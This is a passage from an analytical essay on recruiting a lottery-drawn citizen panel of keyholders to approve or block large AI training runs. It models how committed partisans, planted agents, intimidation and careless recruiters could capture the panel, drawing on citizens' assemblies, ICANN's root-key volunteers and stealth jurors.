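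Next, the organisers would have to warn people that somebody might threaten or bribe them, that their names might leak, and that protection could disrupt their lives. The last step allows for people who agree to everything and then withdraw when the lottery picks them, like the citizens of Turin who reported sick.

The high case has more than 22 willing people for each of the 21 seats, and the low case has fewer than two. This twelvefold difference comes mainly from two steps. The reply rates differ by a factor of 2.5, and the rates for danger differ by a factor of 3.2. The danger step has the largest effect, and both of its figures are invented.

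Turin provides a loose check on the low and high cases. People called by the court had a duty to respond, so they are more like people who have replied to an invitation than like everyone who receives one. In the low case, 10 per cent of those who reply would be willing to take a seat, compared with roughly 6 to 9 per cent of those the Turin court called. The low case is therefore similar to recruitment during a campaign of murder. It may be slightly too pessimistic even for those conditions, because people who volunteer for a panel should be more willing than people summoned by a court. In the high case the figure is 48 per cent, and nothing in the Turin record supports a figure that high for a duty that carries serious danger.

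The risk of capture depends on how many hostile people also accept. Earlier calculations assumed that all 200 would, while this one assumes that only 20 do. In the high case they make up 4 per cent of the people prepared to sit, and their chance of winning the eight seats needed to block a request is about 1 in 4 million. In the low case they make up a third of the pool, and the chance is 38 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the organisers replace everyone who withdraws with another random draw from the pool, and it leaves out quotas.

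Intimidation could therefore help an attacker in two ways, by leaving seats empty and by giving people who are not afraid a larger share of the seats that are filled. Sending more invitations would solve only the first problem. In the low case, about 240,000 invitations would bring the number of ordinary candidates up to the level of the high case, but twelve times as many hostile people would also be invited, and their share would not fall. The Turin court filled its bench by continuing to call people until enough agreed to serve, a method that does not stop hostile people from accepting more often than others.

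The organisers could measure some of the assumed rates by disclosing the workload and the dangers at separate stages and recording how many people leave after each. They could also compare the people who leave with those who stay by age, sex and region. A trial run with keys that unlock nothing would give a first estimate at little risk.

Such an estimate would hold only under the conditions in which the organisers made it. Croce's murder came five days before the Turin court was due to sit, and it changed how people saw a duty they already knew they might have to perform. If someone attacked a person connected with a keyholder panel between the draw and the first meeting, far fewer than 80 per cent of those drawn might take their seats.

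## Who accepts, and how far committed partisans are overrepresented

Committed partisans, who would accept a key to advance a fixed aim, gain seats when they accept more often than everyone else. The calculations so far have assumed how many invited hostile people will accept. A short formula shows how much their eagerness matters, and research on assembly members gives some idea of how eager they might be.

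### The formula and its limit

Suppose the organisers invite *N* people at random. A group that makes up a share *p* of the population receives about *pN* of the invitations. If its members accept at a rate *a*, the group supplies *apN* volunteers. If people in general accept at a rate *A*, the whole pool holds *AN* volunteers. Dividing the first number by the second gives the group's share of the pool:

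share of the pool = *p* × *a* / *A*

Sending more letters gives a bigger pool with the same skew, because a group's overrepresentation depends only on how its acceptance rate compares with the overall rate. If 8 per cent of graduates accept and the overall rate is 4 per cent, graduates' share of the pool is twice their share of the population.

No group can accept at a rate above 100 per cent, so a group's share of the pool can be at most 1/*A* times its share of the population. That limit is 50 times at an overall acceptance rate of 2 per cent, 25 times at 4 per cent and 3.3 times at 30 per cent. The first worked example reached the limit because all the hostile people accepted. The overall rate there was just under 6 per cent, so 1 per cent of the population became 17 per cent of the pool.

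The limit holds no matter how determined the partisans are, as long as they control only their own answers to the invitation. An outside party that placed agents by other means could exceed it.

### Three partisans in every hundred people

Suppose that 3 per cent of adults are committed partisans and that 40 per cent of them would accept an invitation. Of the 20,000 people invited in the worked example, 600 would be partisans, and 240 of those would volunteer. Their share of the pool depends on how many of the other 19,400 people also volunteer.

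| Acceptance rate of everyone else | Other volunteers | Partisans' share of the pool | Partisans' average number of seats out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5,820 | 4% | 0.8 |
| 4% | 776 | 24% | 5 |
| 2% | 388 | 38% | 8 |

The same 240 partisans volunteer in every row. They are a serious threat at the acceptance rates most assemblies report, but a minor nuisance when ordinary people accept as readily as they did for the Australian Citizens' Parliament. The last column is for a random draw without quotas.

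The partisans' 3 per cent share of the population and their 40 per cent acceptance rate are both assumptions. Comparing partisans with everyone else helps show which input matters most. The ratio of partisans to other people in the pool equals their ratio in the population multiplied by the ratio of their acceptance rates. In the middle row, that is 3/97 × 40/4, or about 31 partisans for every 100 other volunteers.

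Doubling the partisans' acceptance rate therefore has exactly the same effect as halving everyone else's, and either change takes the middle row from 24 to 38 per cent. Doubling the number of partisans in the population takes it to 39 per cent. Since proportional changes in the three inputs have nearly equal effects, the input that matters most is the one with the widest range of plausible values:

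| Input varied, with the others as in the middle row | Range tried | Partisans' share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else's acceptance rate | 11% down to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Partisans' acceptance rate | 10% to 100% | 7% to 44% |
| Partisans' share of the population | 0.3% to 10% | 3% to 53% |

The number of partisans is the least certain input, partly because it depends on the definition. One adult in ten might tell a pollster that all large training runs should stop, but far fewer would give up years of their time to stop them. A narrower definition gives a smaller group with a higher acceptance rate, so errors in estimating the group's size and its acceptance rate partly cancel. A designer mainly needs to estimate the product of the two, which is the number of partisans who would accept for every thousand invitations.

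Organisers can influence everyone else's acceptance rate more than they can the other two inputs. That rate should be measured at the end of recruitment, because people can drop out after replying. If ordinary volunteers dropped out at the rate seen in British Columbia and every partisan stayed, the partisans' share would rise from 24 to 33 per cent.

### How members differ from the public

Jacquet reviews earlier research on mini-publics, including the Canadian and Dutch assemblies on electoral reform. He reports that most participants are men, and that participants are older, better educated, more interested in politics and more confident of having an influence than the general population. Spada and Peixoto complain that promoters of these bodies often call them the best way to represent the will of the people and may overlook such findings.

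Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly, which had 60 members and 40 substitutes, shows how large the differences can be. University of Luxembourg researchers surveyed the members and, separately, a sample of the population. Among members, 43 per cent were very interested in politics, compared with 24 per cent of the population, and 80 per cent were satisfied with the government, compared with 60 per cent. The gap was widest on the assembly's own subject, with 77 per cent of members and about half the public saying that protecting the environment was more important than jobs and economic opportunities.

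These gaps are too large to be due to chance in a group of 60. They may understate the skew in political interest, because people who answer surveys about politics are probably more interested in it than people who don't.

If the final draw did not favour people for their opinions, the formula can be used in reverse to estimate how much more likely each group was to accept. The ratio of members who were very interested in politics to the rest was 43 to 57, compared with 24 to 76 in the population. The first ratio is 2.4 times the second, so very interested people were about 2.4 times as likely as others to accept. The same calculation gives 2.7 for people satisfied with the government and a little over 3 for people who put the environment first.

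All three figures are well below the tenfold difference assumed for committed partisans. But each of these groups contains about a quarter of the population or more, and most of its members are not partisans. A small group at the extreme could be much keener than the average for the larger group it belongs to.

The excess of people satisfied with the government raises a different concern for a keyholder panel. People who trust whoever runs the scheme may be more willing to serve, and they may also approve requests too readily, which could make the panel useless as a check even if no member meant harm.

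### Belief in one's own influence

Psychologists use the term locus of control for how far people believe that they control what happens in their own lives. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, in *Representative Personalities?*, a draft paper, tested whether this belief affects who joins an assembly and whether a different letter would change that. The Austrian government held nine one-day assemblies in autumn 2023 on the lessons of the pandemic, one in each federal state. The national statistics office invited 14,999 people, and each received one of three letters at random:

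- The standard letter asked for people's **ideas** and proposed solutions.
- The second letter asked for their **experiences** and problems.
- The third letter stressed giving a **voice** to people who had not been heard much before.

The "voice" letter drew about 17 per cent more acceptances than the standard one, while the "experience" letter made almost no difference.

At the assemblies, 316 members answered questions about locus of control. They averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, where a higher score means a stronger sense of control, compared with 3.50 in a survey of 2,603 Austrians. That gap is more than half the typical spread in Austrians' scores. Age may explain a little of it, because the survey was aimed at people aged 18 to 59, while assembly members could be as old as 89. Members who received the "voice" letter scored 0.13 to 0.18 points lower than those who received the standard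 letter. The "voice" letter therefore made the assemblies somewhat more representative in this respect, but most of the gap remained.

Bechtold and colleagues report that the "voice" letter slightly discouraged people without a *Matura*, the Austrian school-leaving certificate, although they had expected it to work best on this group. The result is doubtful because the regression appears to compare people without a *Matura* who received the "voice" letter with everyone who received the standard one, including those who had a *Matura*. People without a *Matura* accept less often whichever letter they get, so the comparison could produce a negative figure even if the "voice" letter worked equally well on both groups.

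The finding on sense of control matters because it shows self-selection on a trait that censuses don't record, and they don't record fixed aims concerning AI compute either. A strong sense of control doesn't indicate a hostile aim, and may well make someone a better keyholder.

The paper also offers a simple model of the decision to accept, which suggests how a key might change it. In the model, a person's motivation is the value they place on the outcome plus the satisfaction of taking part, multiplied by how able they feel to contribute. They accept if their motivation is at least as large as the burden of serving. Partisans care a great deal about the outcome, so they would still accept when the time or danger involved put most people off. A key would also make members feel more able to affect the outcome. Because the model multiplies this feeling by how much they care, it would most increase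 the motivation of those who care most.

### How realistic is 40 per cent?

The best check on the acceptance rate assumed for partisans comes from Climate Assembly UK, whose volunteer records Flanigan and colleagues obtained. Invitation letters went to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible residents, of whom 1,727 volunteered, an acceptance rate of 2.9 per cent.

The organisers asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. Only four of the 1,715 volunteers in the analysis were "not at all concerned". A proportional panel would have given people with that view 6.5 of its 110 seats, so they made up about 6 per cent of the population. This implies that about 3,500 of them lived in the households that received a letter, and that only about one in 900 volunteered, compared with one in 35 of all those invited. The gap may be smaller, because the population figure comes from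 a 2016 survey and fewer people may have been unconcerned by 2020, and because some volunteers may have overstated their concern. Even if the true number of unconcerned people were half as large, only one in 450 would have volunteered.

Many of them probably had no interest in the subject. Others must have been convinced sceptics with good reason to want to influence an assembly on cutting emissions, yet almost none came forward. This is evidence that not every kind of partisan will rush to accept. Some sceptics may have expected the assembly to ignore them, or thought that attending would lend it credibility. They would have less reason to stay away from a panel on which eight votes could block a decision.

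Flanigan and colleagues also estimated how likely different people were to volunteer. They had no data on the people who declined, so they compared the volunteers with a survey of the general population. Their model starts with a baseline probability that is the same for everybody and multiplies it by another probability for each characteristic, such as age or education. Because no probability can exceed one, the baseline is the highest acceptance rate the model allows anyone to have.

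This ceiling was 8.8 per cent when the model used only demographic characteristics, and 24.3 per cent when it also included concern about climate change. If committed partisans accepted at the higher rate, they would make up 16 per cent of the pool in the middle row of the worked example, instead of 24 per cent. The assumed 40 per cent is therefore higher than anything the British data show. It is not absurd, though, because adding a single question about attitudes nearly tripled the ceiling, and a question that identified the most committed people might have raised it further.

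The same analysis includes a group about as small as the partisans in the example. According to the model, roughly 1 per cent of the population had a more than 15 per cent chance of volunteering, and these people made up 6.8 per cent of the actual volunteers. The pool-share formula gives them an average acceptance rate of about 20 per cent.

| Group | Share of the population | Share of those selected or volunteering | Acceptance rate relative to everyone else's |
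|---|---|---|---|
| Very interested in politics, Luxembourg | 24% | 43% of members | 2.4 times |
| Satisfied with the government, Luxembourg | 60% | 80% of members | 2.7 times |
| Put the environment before jobs, Luxembourg | about 51% | 77% of members | about 3 times |
| Most willing people, UK | about 1% | 6.8% of volunteers | about 7 times |
| Not at all concerned about climate change, UK | about 6% | 0.2% of volunteers | about 1/27 |
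| Committed partisans, worked example | 3% | 24% of volunteers | 10 times, **assumed** |

Moderate differences can also combine into a large one. If political interest and concern for the environment acted independently in Luxembourg, a person with both would be seven or eight times as likely to accept as a person with neither. The two probably overlap, so the true figure is probably smaller. A designer could reasonably plan for partisans to be between three and ten times as likely to accept as other people. If partisans were 3 per cent of the population, they would then make up between 8 and 24 per cent of the pool.

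### Are strong partisans keener at all?

Some American evidence points the other way. Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) argue in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* that the people most interested in deliberating are those least likely to take part in ordinary party politics.

A 2006 survey asked a national sample about a hypothetical session in which citizens would discuss policy. The session's length, topic, format and payment were randomly varied, as was whether an official would take part. Overall, 83 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat interested. Younger people, people on lower incomes and members of racial minorities were more willing than others, the reverse of the usual pattern in voting. People with strong party loyalties were slightly less willing than those with weak ones, but the difference was small and could be due to chance.

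Expressing interest in a hypothetical session is easy, so people were also invited to real online sessions on immigration policy with their own member of Congress. Of the people asked, 65 per cent agreed in principle, and 34 per cent of those given a session turned up. Strength of party loyalty again made no significant difference to whether people agreed or turned up.

Neblo and colleagues explain this by people's reasons for avoiding politics. They asked 404 people how their interest in getting involved would change if self-serving officials and special interests had more influence, or less. Sixty-two per cent said they would be more interested if these groups had less influence and less interested if they had more, while 8 per cent said the opposite. If Neblo and colleagues are right, many people who stay out of politics would take part in something they trusted, and an honest panel could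 attract enough of them to reduce the partisans' share.

This is good evidence against the idea that only party activists volunteer, but weak evidence about a keyholder panel. The respondents already belonged to survey panels, and the real sessions lasted an hour and participants had no vote. The high acceptance rate also limited overrepresentation: when 65 per cent accept, no group's share of those who accept can be more than about 1.5 times its share of those asked. Counting only those who turned up, the rate is about 22 per cent and the limit is 4.5 times, compared with 25 times at a rate of 4 per cent.

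Party loyalty is also the wrong measure of commitment here, because a loyal Democrat or Republican may have no opinion about AI, and someone determined to stop every training run may belong to no party. General political interest did predict willingness in the hypothetical study, and people who paid more attention to immigration were more likely to take part in the real one. So the finding that party loyalty makes no difference is compatible with the skew in Luxembourg, where members differed from the public in their interest in politics and opinions on the issue.

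### Interest, opinion and a closed mind

People who follow AI news out of interest, or who hold a strong opinion such as that most frontier training runs are too dangerous, don't threaten the panel in the way that committed partisans do, because they may still change their vote when the evidence changes.

Suppose a keyholder starts out thinking a proposed run is four times as likely to be dangerous as safe. The panel then sees test results that would be 40 times as likely if the run were safe as if it were dangerous. A keyholder who weighs this evidence properly should now think the run is ten times as likely to be safe as dangerous. Someone with no initial opinion would have needed less evidence to reach that view, but enough evidence will persuade either of them. A committed partisan votes the same way whatever the tests show, and only committed partisans count towards capture.

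None of the studies measured whether members were unwilling to change their minds. The Luxembourg survey found that members were more interested and had a different balance of opinion, and the Austrian experiment found that members believed more strongly in their own influence. A panel with such a skew could still decide badly, even if every member was open to persuasion. If three-quarters of its members began with a strong presumption against large training runs, it would refuse some requests that a representative panel would have approved. Better representation would remedy that, but a member with a fixed aim does harm even on a panel that mirrors the population exactly.

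A designer who took the 3 per cent from a poll of strong opinions would probably overstate the risk of capture. Suppose only a third of those people are immovable. If they accept at the same 40 per cent rate as the rest of the 3 per cent, they make up 8 per cent of the pool in the middle row instead of 24 per cent. But people with a fixed aim may be the keenest to serve. If 80 per cent of them accept, their share rises to 15 per cent.

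## How a planted agent could reach a seat

An outside party that wants a planted agent on the panel, such as a foreign government or a company seeking approval for its own training run, has more options than a committed partisan. It can wait for someone it already controls to be invited by chance, get help from someone who carries out the recruitment, or tell its agents to apply if the organisers publicly call for volunteers. Waiting is very unlikely to work in a large country. The other two methods could work much better because they don't depend on a random invitation.

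### Random invitation and an open call

Suppose an outside party controls 1,000 of the 250 million adults in the worked example, and all 1,000 would accept a key. Each has a 1 in 12,500 chance of being invited, so on average 0.08 agents get a letter, and there is a 92 per cent chance that none do. An invited agent competes with about 800 other volunteers for 21 seats and has a 2.6 per cent chance of getting one. The chance that at least one agent reaches the panel is therefore about 1 in 480.

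Like partisans, the agents benefit from other people's reluctance to serve. In a pure lottery the chance would be only about 1 in 12,000. But the agents' eagerness cannot make up for their small numbers. To win one seat on average, the outside party would need about 40 agents in the volunteer pool, which means about half a million in the population. To win the eight seats that can block a request, it would need about six million, and a secret organisation of that size is hard to imagine. Partisans need no organisation, and the 3 per cent of adults assumed earlier comes to 7.5 million people.

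Suppose the organisers instead advertise the role and draw the panel at random from whoever applies. If 1,000 people apply and 50 of them are agents, the 21-seat panel has a 66 per cent chance of including at least one agent. It will include about one on average, 500 times as many as under random invitation. The chance of eight agents is still only about 1 in 360,000, so the main danger at this level of infiltration is a leak.

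The figure of 50 is invented, and under an open call the attacker decides how many agents apply. If all 1,000 agents applied alongside 950 sincere volunteers, they would have a 92 per cent chance of winning at least eight seats and a 12 per cent chance of winning the fourteen needed to authorise a run.

| How people enter the pool | Agents in the pool, on average | Agents' average number of seats out of 21 | Chance of at least one agent |
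|---|---|---|---|
| Random invitation, 1,000 agents in the population | 0.08, with about 800 others | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Open call, 50 agents apply | 50, with 950 others | 1 | 66% |
| Open call, 1,000 agents apply | 1,000, with 950 others | 11 | almost certain |

Random invitation protects only the selection of members. An outside party could still bribe or threaten them once it knows who they are, which may well be easier than planting someone.

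### Small populations and short lists

The protection comes from the size of the population, so it weakens quickly when fewer people are eligible. The list might be narrowed because a city or a small country wants its own panel, or because the organisers want only people with technical training, who would understand the requests better. The next table changes only the number of eligible people, keeping the 1,000 agents, the 20,000 invitations and the 4 per cent acceptance rate for everyone else.

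| Eligible people | Agents who receive a letter, on average | Agents' average number of seats out of 21 | Chance of at least one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 2.5 million | 8 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 250,000 | 80 | 1.9 | 87% |

An outside party would probably find it harder to place 1,000 agents in a small population, but it would need fewer. Ten agents on a register of 2,500 qualified engineers make up the same share of the list as 1,000 among 250,000, and they too would win nearly two seats on average. People can also choose to join a professional register. If the organisers announced years ahead that they would draw keyholders from it, an outside party would have time to get its agents qualified. Opening the draw to all adults avoids this, but the keyholders would need more training.

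A further weakness of small places is that people there know each other. German organisers face this problem because the country has no central population register. Each of its 10,755 municipalities keeps its own, as *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* explains, and getting access to each takes a lot of work. Organisers therefore draw a limited number of municipalities and send all their letters to people who live there. The smallest municipality in Germany has nine residents.

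The organisers of Germany's assembly on democracy capped invitations at 2 per cent of a municipality's population. Without a cap, according to Bürgerrat Demokratie, one family or circle of friends might by chance have represented a whole municipality. When a municipality was due more letters than the cap allowed, the organisers added the next municipality in their random order and spread the letters between the two. In Schleswig-Holstein, a state with some very small municipalities, they ended up with as many as ten municipalities in the smallest size class.

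The same cap would help against agents who live near each other. If the lottery picks a village of 1,000 where 50 people take direction from the same outside party, and the organisers send 100 letters there, about five of the 50 would receive one. A 2 per cent cap would limit the village to 20 letters, and about one would go to a member of the group. Many German municipalities already object, on privacy grounds, to letting organisers contact more than about 10 per cent of their residents, but a 10 per cent limit would still allow the 100 letters.

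Capping the number of letters sent to a village makes it less likely that several members of a group will be invited in the same draw. This helps because a panel with a threshold can cope with one hostile keyholder much better than with eight. The cap does not necessarily reduce the number of agents invited in the long run, though. To give every resident of the country the same chance of an invitation, the organisers must pick a capped village more often to make up for sending it fewer letters.

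A country with a national register can avoid this kind of clustering by drawing individuals directly. Britain and the United States have no such register, so organisers there write to households picked at random from postal lists. Anyone eligible in the household can then reply, which makes it harder to check that a volunteer is someone the lottery reached.

### Recruiters who ignore the draw

All these calculations assume that the people who carry out the lottery follow its results. In 2018, a recruiter for the Irish Citizens' Assembly did not follow them. The assembly, which sat from 2016 to 2018, had 99 members and a chair, and considered subjects including abortion, climate change and how the state should hold referendums. A market research company, RED C, recruited the members by knocking on doors.

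According to a statement from the Citizens' Assembly (2018), RED C assigned each interviewer a small district. The interviewer picked a starting address at random, called at every *n*th house, and chose someone at random within the household, while keeping to quotas for age, sex and social class. The assembly accepted no direct applications, and interviewers could not recruit friends or relatives together.

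The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of Members* page counts 53 replacements for members who left after the first meeting. Thirteen joined before the meeting of 13 and 14 January 2018, and one recruiter had found seven of these by phone, through friends and family, instead of going from door to door.

The assembly's secretariat discovered this through a random check of how members had joined. It raised the matter with RED C, which audited its recruitment from the start of the project. The company concluded that the incident was isolated, and the assembly published the audit. By then the seven had attended one weekend meeting and voted. The assembly removed them. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that RED C apologised and suspended the recruiter pending an internal investigation.

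The votes were harder to correct. The chair, Mary Laffoy, concluded that nobody could now determine the majority view on four of the ballot questions, presumably because the organisers did not know how the seven had voted. One of the four questions, on how to count votes in a referendum with more than two options, had a majority of 52 per cent. If all 99 members voted, that was 51 votes to 48, and if all seven were in the majority, removing their votes would have made it 44 to 48. The assembly disclosed the problem in its report to parliament.

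The lapse also gave opponents a reason to attack decisions the seven had no part in. The Pro Life Campaign said the lapse put a "question mark" over holding a referendum on the constitutional ban on abortion, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens’ Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018). Laffoy replied that the incident had nothing to do with the assembly's work on abortion, as The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly chair has ‘full confidence’ in recruitment process* reported. After a similar lapse, a keyholder panel could expect people who disliked its earlier approvals to attack them in the same way.

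Nothing suggests that the seven had an agenda or that the recruiter wanted more than an easier job over Christmas. Carelessness alone filled more than half the places in that round with one person's contacts. Seven hostile holders on the 21-seat panel would be one short of a blocking group, and a corrupt recruiter would presumably hide what they had in common more carefully.

A recruiter could do less damage in the worked example than in Ireland, where a recruiter could fill seats directly and would need only one false name per seat. In the worked example, the organisers draw the panel at random from a pool of about 800, so a recruiter who added 40 false names to the pool would win one seat on average. This is still far more efficient than relying on the lottery, since an outside party would need half a million agents to do as well that way.

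The best defence is a list that the recruiter cannot change. If the organisers draw names from a register and give a copy to an independent body before any letters go out, that body can check every volunteer against it. Door-to-door recruitment creates no such list, so a supervisor can only ask people afterwards how they came to take part. The Irish method included a follow-up call from RED C's own call centre to confirm that each person had been recruited properly, but the secretariat's separate check exposed the problem. A keyholder panel should complete a similar separate check before anyone receives a key.

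### The volunteers who hold the internet's root keys

An open call can still produce a working panel of keyholders, and the internet has relied on one since 2010. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and its top level is called the root zone. Digital signatures let software confirm that nobody has altered the addresses, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root zone key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is responsible for that key through a function called IANA, and outside volunteers help guard it.

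In 2010 ICANN invited people from the technical community to submit statements of interest, and it chose 21 keyholders and some backups from those who did. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) records that keyholders could not be affiliated with ICANN, the US Department of Commerce or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The call was open for a limited period, but Abley's *New TCR Selection Process* (2017) reports that it would become permanent and that staff would review the statements on file whenever a place fell vacant.

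Abley, who had helped set up the original process, recalled a worry that too few people from Africa would volunteer. That worry turned out to be unfounded, but he thought the scheme had far too few women. ICANN selected for geographic spread but not for gender, so it corrected only the geographic skew among its volunteers.

The selection involves no lottery at any stage. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists integrity, sound judgement, an understanding of the domain name system and a willingness to serve unpaid, though ICANN offers help with travel costs. Staff judge the candidates against these criteria and try to keep the group diverse. Those they choose must pass a background check covering past employment, references, education and, where the law allows, financial records. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires a new check every five years.

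Fourteen of the 21 are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure facilities in the United States. Each officer keeps a physical key to a safe deposit box that holds a smart card. The device containing the root key works only with cards from three of the seven officers. The other seven volunteers hold parts of a recovery key, and five of them must come together to restore the system after a disaster. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the keyholders to come from separate organisations. This serves much the same purpose as the German cap, since it stops one employer from accumulating several keys.

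IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) assumes that 5 per cent of the people in trusted roles, including these volunteers, are dishonest. It requires people to be combined so that the chance of a colluding group is below one in a million. The volunteer officers alone would not meet that standard. If each of seven officers has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are is about 1 in 270. The rest of the protection comes from four other people who must also take part: one who runs the ceremony, an internal witness, and two who control the safes.

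The 5 per cent happens to match the open-call example above, in which 50 of 1,000 volunteers were agents. On ICANN's assumption, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one of its 21 keyholders is dishonest. The scheme tolerates this because one dishonest keyholder can do very little. The calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's, which is reasonable for ordinary corruption but not when an outside party plants several agents at once.

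The open call is safe for ICANN for several reasons that would not apply to a panel that controlled compute. ICANN's volunteers do not decide what the key signs. In *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2015) describes himself as mainly a witness, who checked that nobody had tampered with the sealed bags or forced the deposit boxes. In an emergency, he writes, ICANN's staff would drill the boxes open and use the cards themselves, so the officers have no real veto. They also have little to leak, since ICANN publishes recordings of the ceremonies. An agent among them would gain much less than one who could vote on a training run and read confidential material about it.

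ICANN's screening also depends on reputation. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* seeks recognised members of a technical community, whose colleagues have known their work for years. An outside party would need a long time to build such a career for an agent. Ordinary citizens have no comparable record to inspect. ICANN itself chooses the people who watch over its handling of the key. If an AI company or a ministry chose the citizens who could refuse its requests, few people would regard them as independent. Avoiding that problem is one of the main reasons for using a lottery.

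The terms are also long. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21 representatives by name and country, and four of them have served since 2010. Long service builds experience, but it also gives an outside party years to approach people whose names are public.

### Jurors who hide an agenda

The 5 per cent dishonesty rate is an assumption, and there is little direct evidence about how many people would lie to get onto a panel. The nearest evidence comes from American courts, where lawyers worry about "stealth jurors". Robbins's *What is a stealth juror?* defines one as a potential juror with an agenda who may lie to the court and so deny the defendant a fair trial. Courts try to find them by questioning every potential juror before the jury is complete, a process called voir dire.

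ABA Journal's *Rogue Jurors* describes Jovanda Blackson, a juror in a murder trial in Washington, DC. She denied knowing either of the two defendants, although she had known one since grade school. According to prosecutors, she winked at him when she arrived and later conspired with his wife to win an acquittal or a mistrial. The jury deadlocked, and the judge declared a mistrial for both men. Her deception was discovered only after a tip from a jailhouse informant. Blackson went to prison for six and a half years, and a second jury convicted both defendants.

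Blackson apparently turned up for ordinary jury duty, recognised a man she knew and started working for him from the inside. Nobody seems to have arranged for her to be on that jury, so her case shows that someone chosen by an honest draw can become an agent if they already have ties to one of the parties. Such ties are more likely when a court draws jurors from a single city than when organisers draw a panel from a whole country.

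Estimates of how common they are differ widely, and none is reliable. Experts told ABA Journal that such people are rare, but Philip Anthony, a jury consultant, said his research showed that 15 to 18 per cent of people summoned are biased and seek to serve so that they can comment on a trial or influence it. That would put about two of them on an unscreened jury of twelve. The article does not explain how he reached the figure, and he is paid to help lawyers choose juries. Wanting to influence a trial is also much more common than lying to get onto a jury, let alone doing so for an outside party.

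Jennifer Anderson, who prosecuted the Blackson case, suspected that stealth jurors were more common than people admitted, because her office so often saw a single juror hold out and force a mistrial. But a lone holdout may have honest doubts, so counting mistrials would not show how common stealth jurors are. The worry tends to grow with the fame of the case. When Michael Jackson went on trial in 2005, more than half of the roughly 400 people summoned said they could serve for up to six months. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that this alarmed legal consultants, some of whom suspected that the willing included fans or people hoping to sell their stories. They based this on how many were willing to serve, and nobody had counted how many had a hidden motive.

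Gregory Mize, then a judge in Washington, collected better evidence about concealment. In 1998 he began questioning potential jurors one at a time in a private room, including the 28 per cent who had not responded to any question in open court. In 27 of 30 trials, these interviews led him to dismiss between one and four more people. One person who had kept quiet in court turned out to be engaged to the defendant. Most of the others had less sinister reasons for their silence, such as relatives in the police, strong feelings against the police after bad experiences, poor English or a mental impairment.

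Mize's interviews show that people often withhold relevant facts, but they did not measure how many had planned to deceive the court. Jurors also give false answers because they misunderstand a question or are ashamed of an old arrest. Tom Shields, a jury commissioner in Ohio, said that some adjust their answers because they think only sitting on a case counts as real service. An eager volunteer for a keyholder panel might do the same without intending to misuse the key.

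The known cases are also a poor guide to the total, because courts found many of them by luck. A newspaper preparing to cover the verdict in the corruption trial of George Ryan, a former governor of Illinois, discovered that two jurors' questionnaires did not match public records, and the judge replaced both jurors. In Massachusetts, a murder case collapsed after it emerged that at least four jurors had lied about their criminal records. The district attorney, Daniel Conley, then started checking the records of jurors in serious cases. He was surprised by how many discrepancies he found at first, but said they became less common as more people dropped out before the jury was complete.

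Private interviews and record checks would be cheap for a panel of 21, and they would probably catch a volunteer who was engaged to an employee of the company seeking approval or who had hidden a conviction. But a competent outside party would choose agents with clean records and tell them what to say. The 1 in 12,500 chance of an invitation is a much stronger defence against those agents than any interview.

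## Raising acceptance before the draw

Random invitation keeps most planted agents off the panel in a large country, but committed partisans are numerous enough to receive hundreds of invitations. In the worked example they make up 24 per cent of the pool, mainly because only 4 per cent of other people accept. A random draw from that pool has about a 10 per cent chance of giving them the eight seats they need to block a request. Organisers cannot stop partisans from accepting, but they can try to persuade more of the others to accept. This is the most direct way to reduce skew because, unlike a quota, it works even for traits that nobody has measured, such as a fixed aim.

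A measure that raises every group's acceptance rate by the same proportion enlarges the pool but, by the pool-share formula, leaves each group's share unchanged. Organisers therefore need measures that raise acceptance more among ordinary people than among partisans. They have some reason for optimism, since partisans who already accept at 40 per cent can become at most two and a half times as likely to accept, while the rate for everyone else could in principle rise 25-fold.

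### Reminders and home visits

The cheapest change is to the invitation letter. Bechtold and colleagues tested a "voice" letter, but a gain like the one it produced would raise an acceptance rate of 4 per cent only to 4.7 per cent.

Reminders can have a larger effect. The German National Cohort, a long-term health study, draws people from local registers and invites them to a medical examination. Krist, Bedir and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of home visits as an additional recruitment step*, followed five waves of invitations in the city of Halle. The first invitation brought in 14.4 per cent of women and 10.4 per cent of men. Two reminders added 10.2 and 8.7 percentage points, raising participation by 70 to 85 per cent. A third reminder added only 2.4 points, and home visits made instead added 2.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

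Repeat visits might have recruited more people. Recruiters visited each of 358 people who had not responded once, and found someone at home at 142 addresses. Those 142 visits produced 27 participants (19 per cent), while leaving a card at the other 216 addresses produced one.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of professors that randomly varied payment and reminders. Only 1.9 per cent of those who received neither completed the survey, compared with about 4.5 per cent of those who received the strongest combination, and reminders had a much larger effect than payment. Holding a key is far more demanding than taking an examination or completing a questionnaire, so the same reminders would probably achieve less for a keyholder panel.

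In Halle, people who joined after a visit resembled those who had answered the letters. People in their twenties had responded best from the start, and their participation also rose most after the third reminder and the visits. In Berlin, by contrast, visits brought in different people. A Turkish-speaking recruiter visited 613 people of Turkish descent who had ignored letters written only in German, and 40 took part. They had less education, lower incomes and weaker German than those who had answered by post. Krist and colleagues could not tell whether the visit or the language made the difference.

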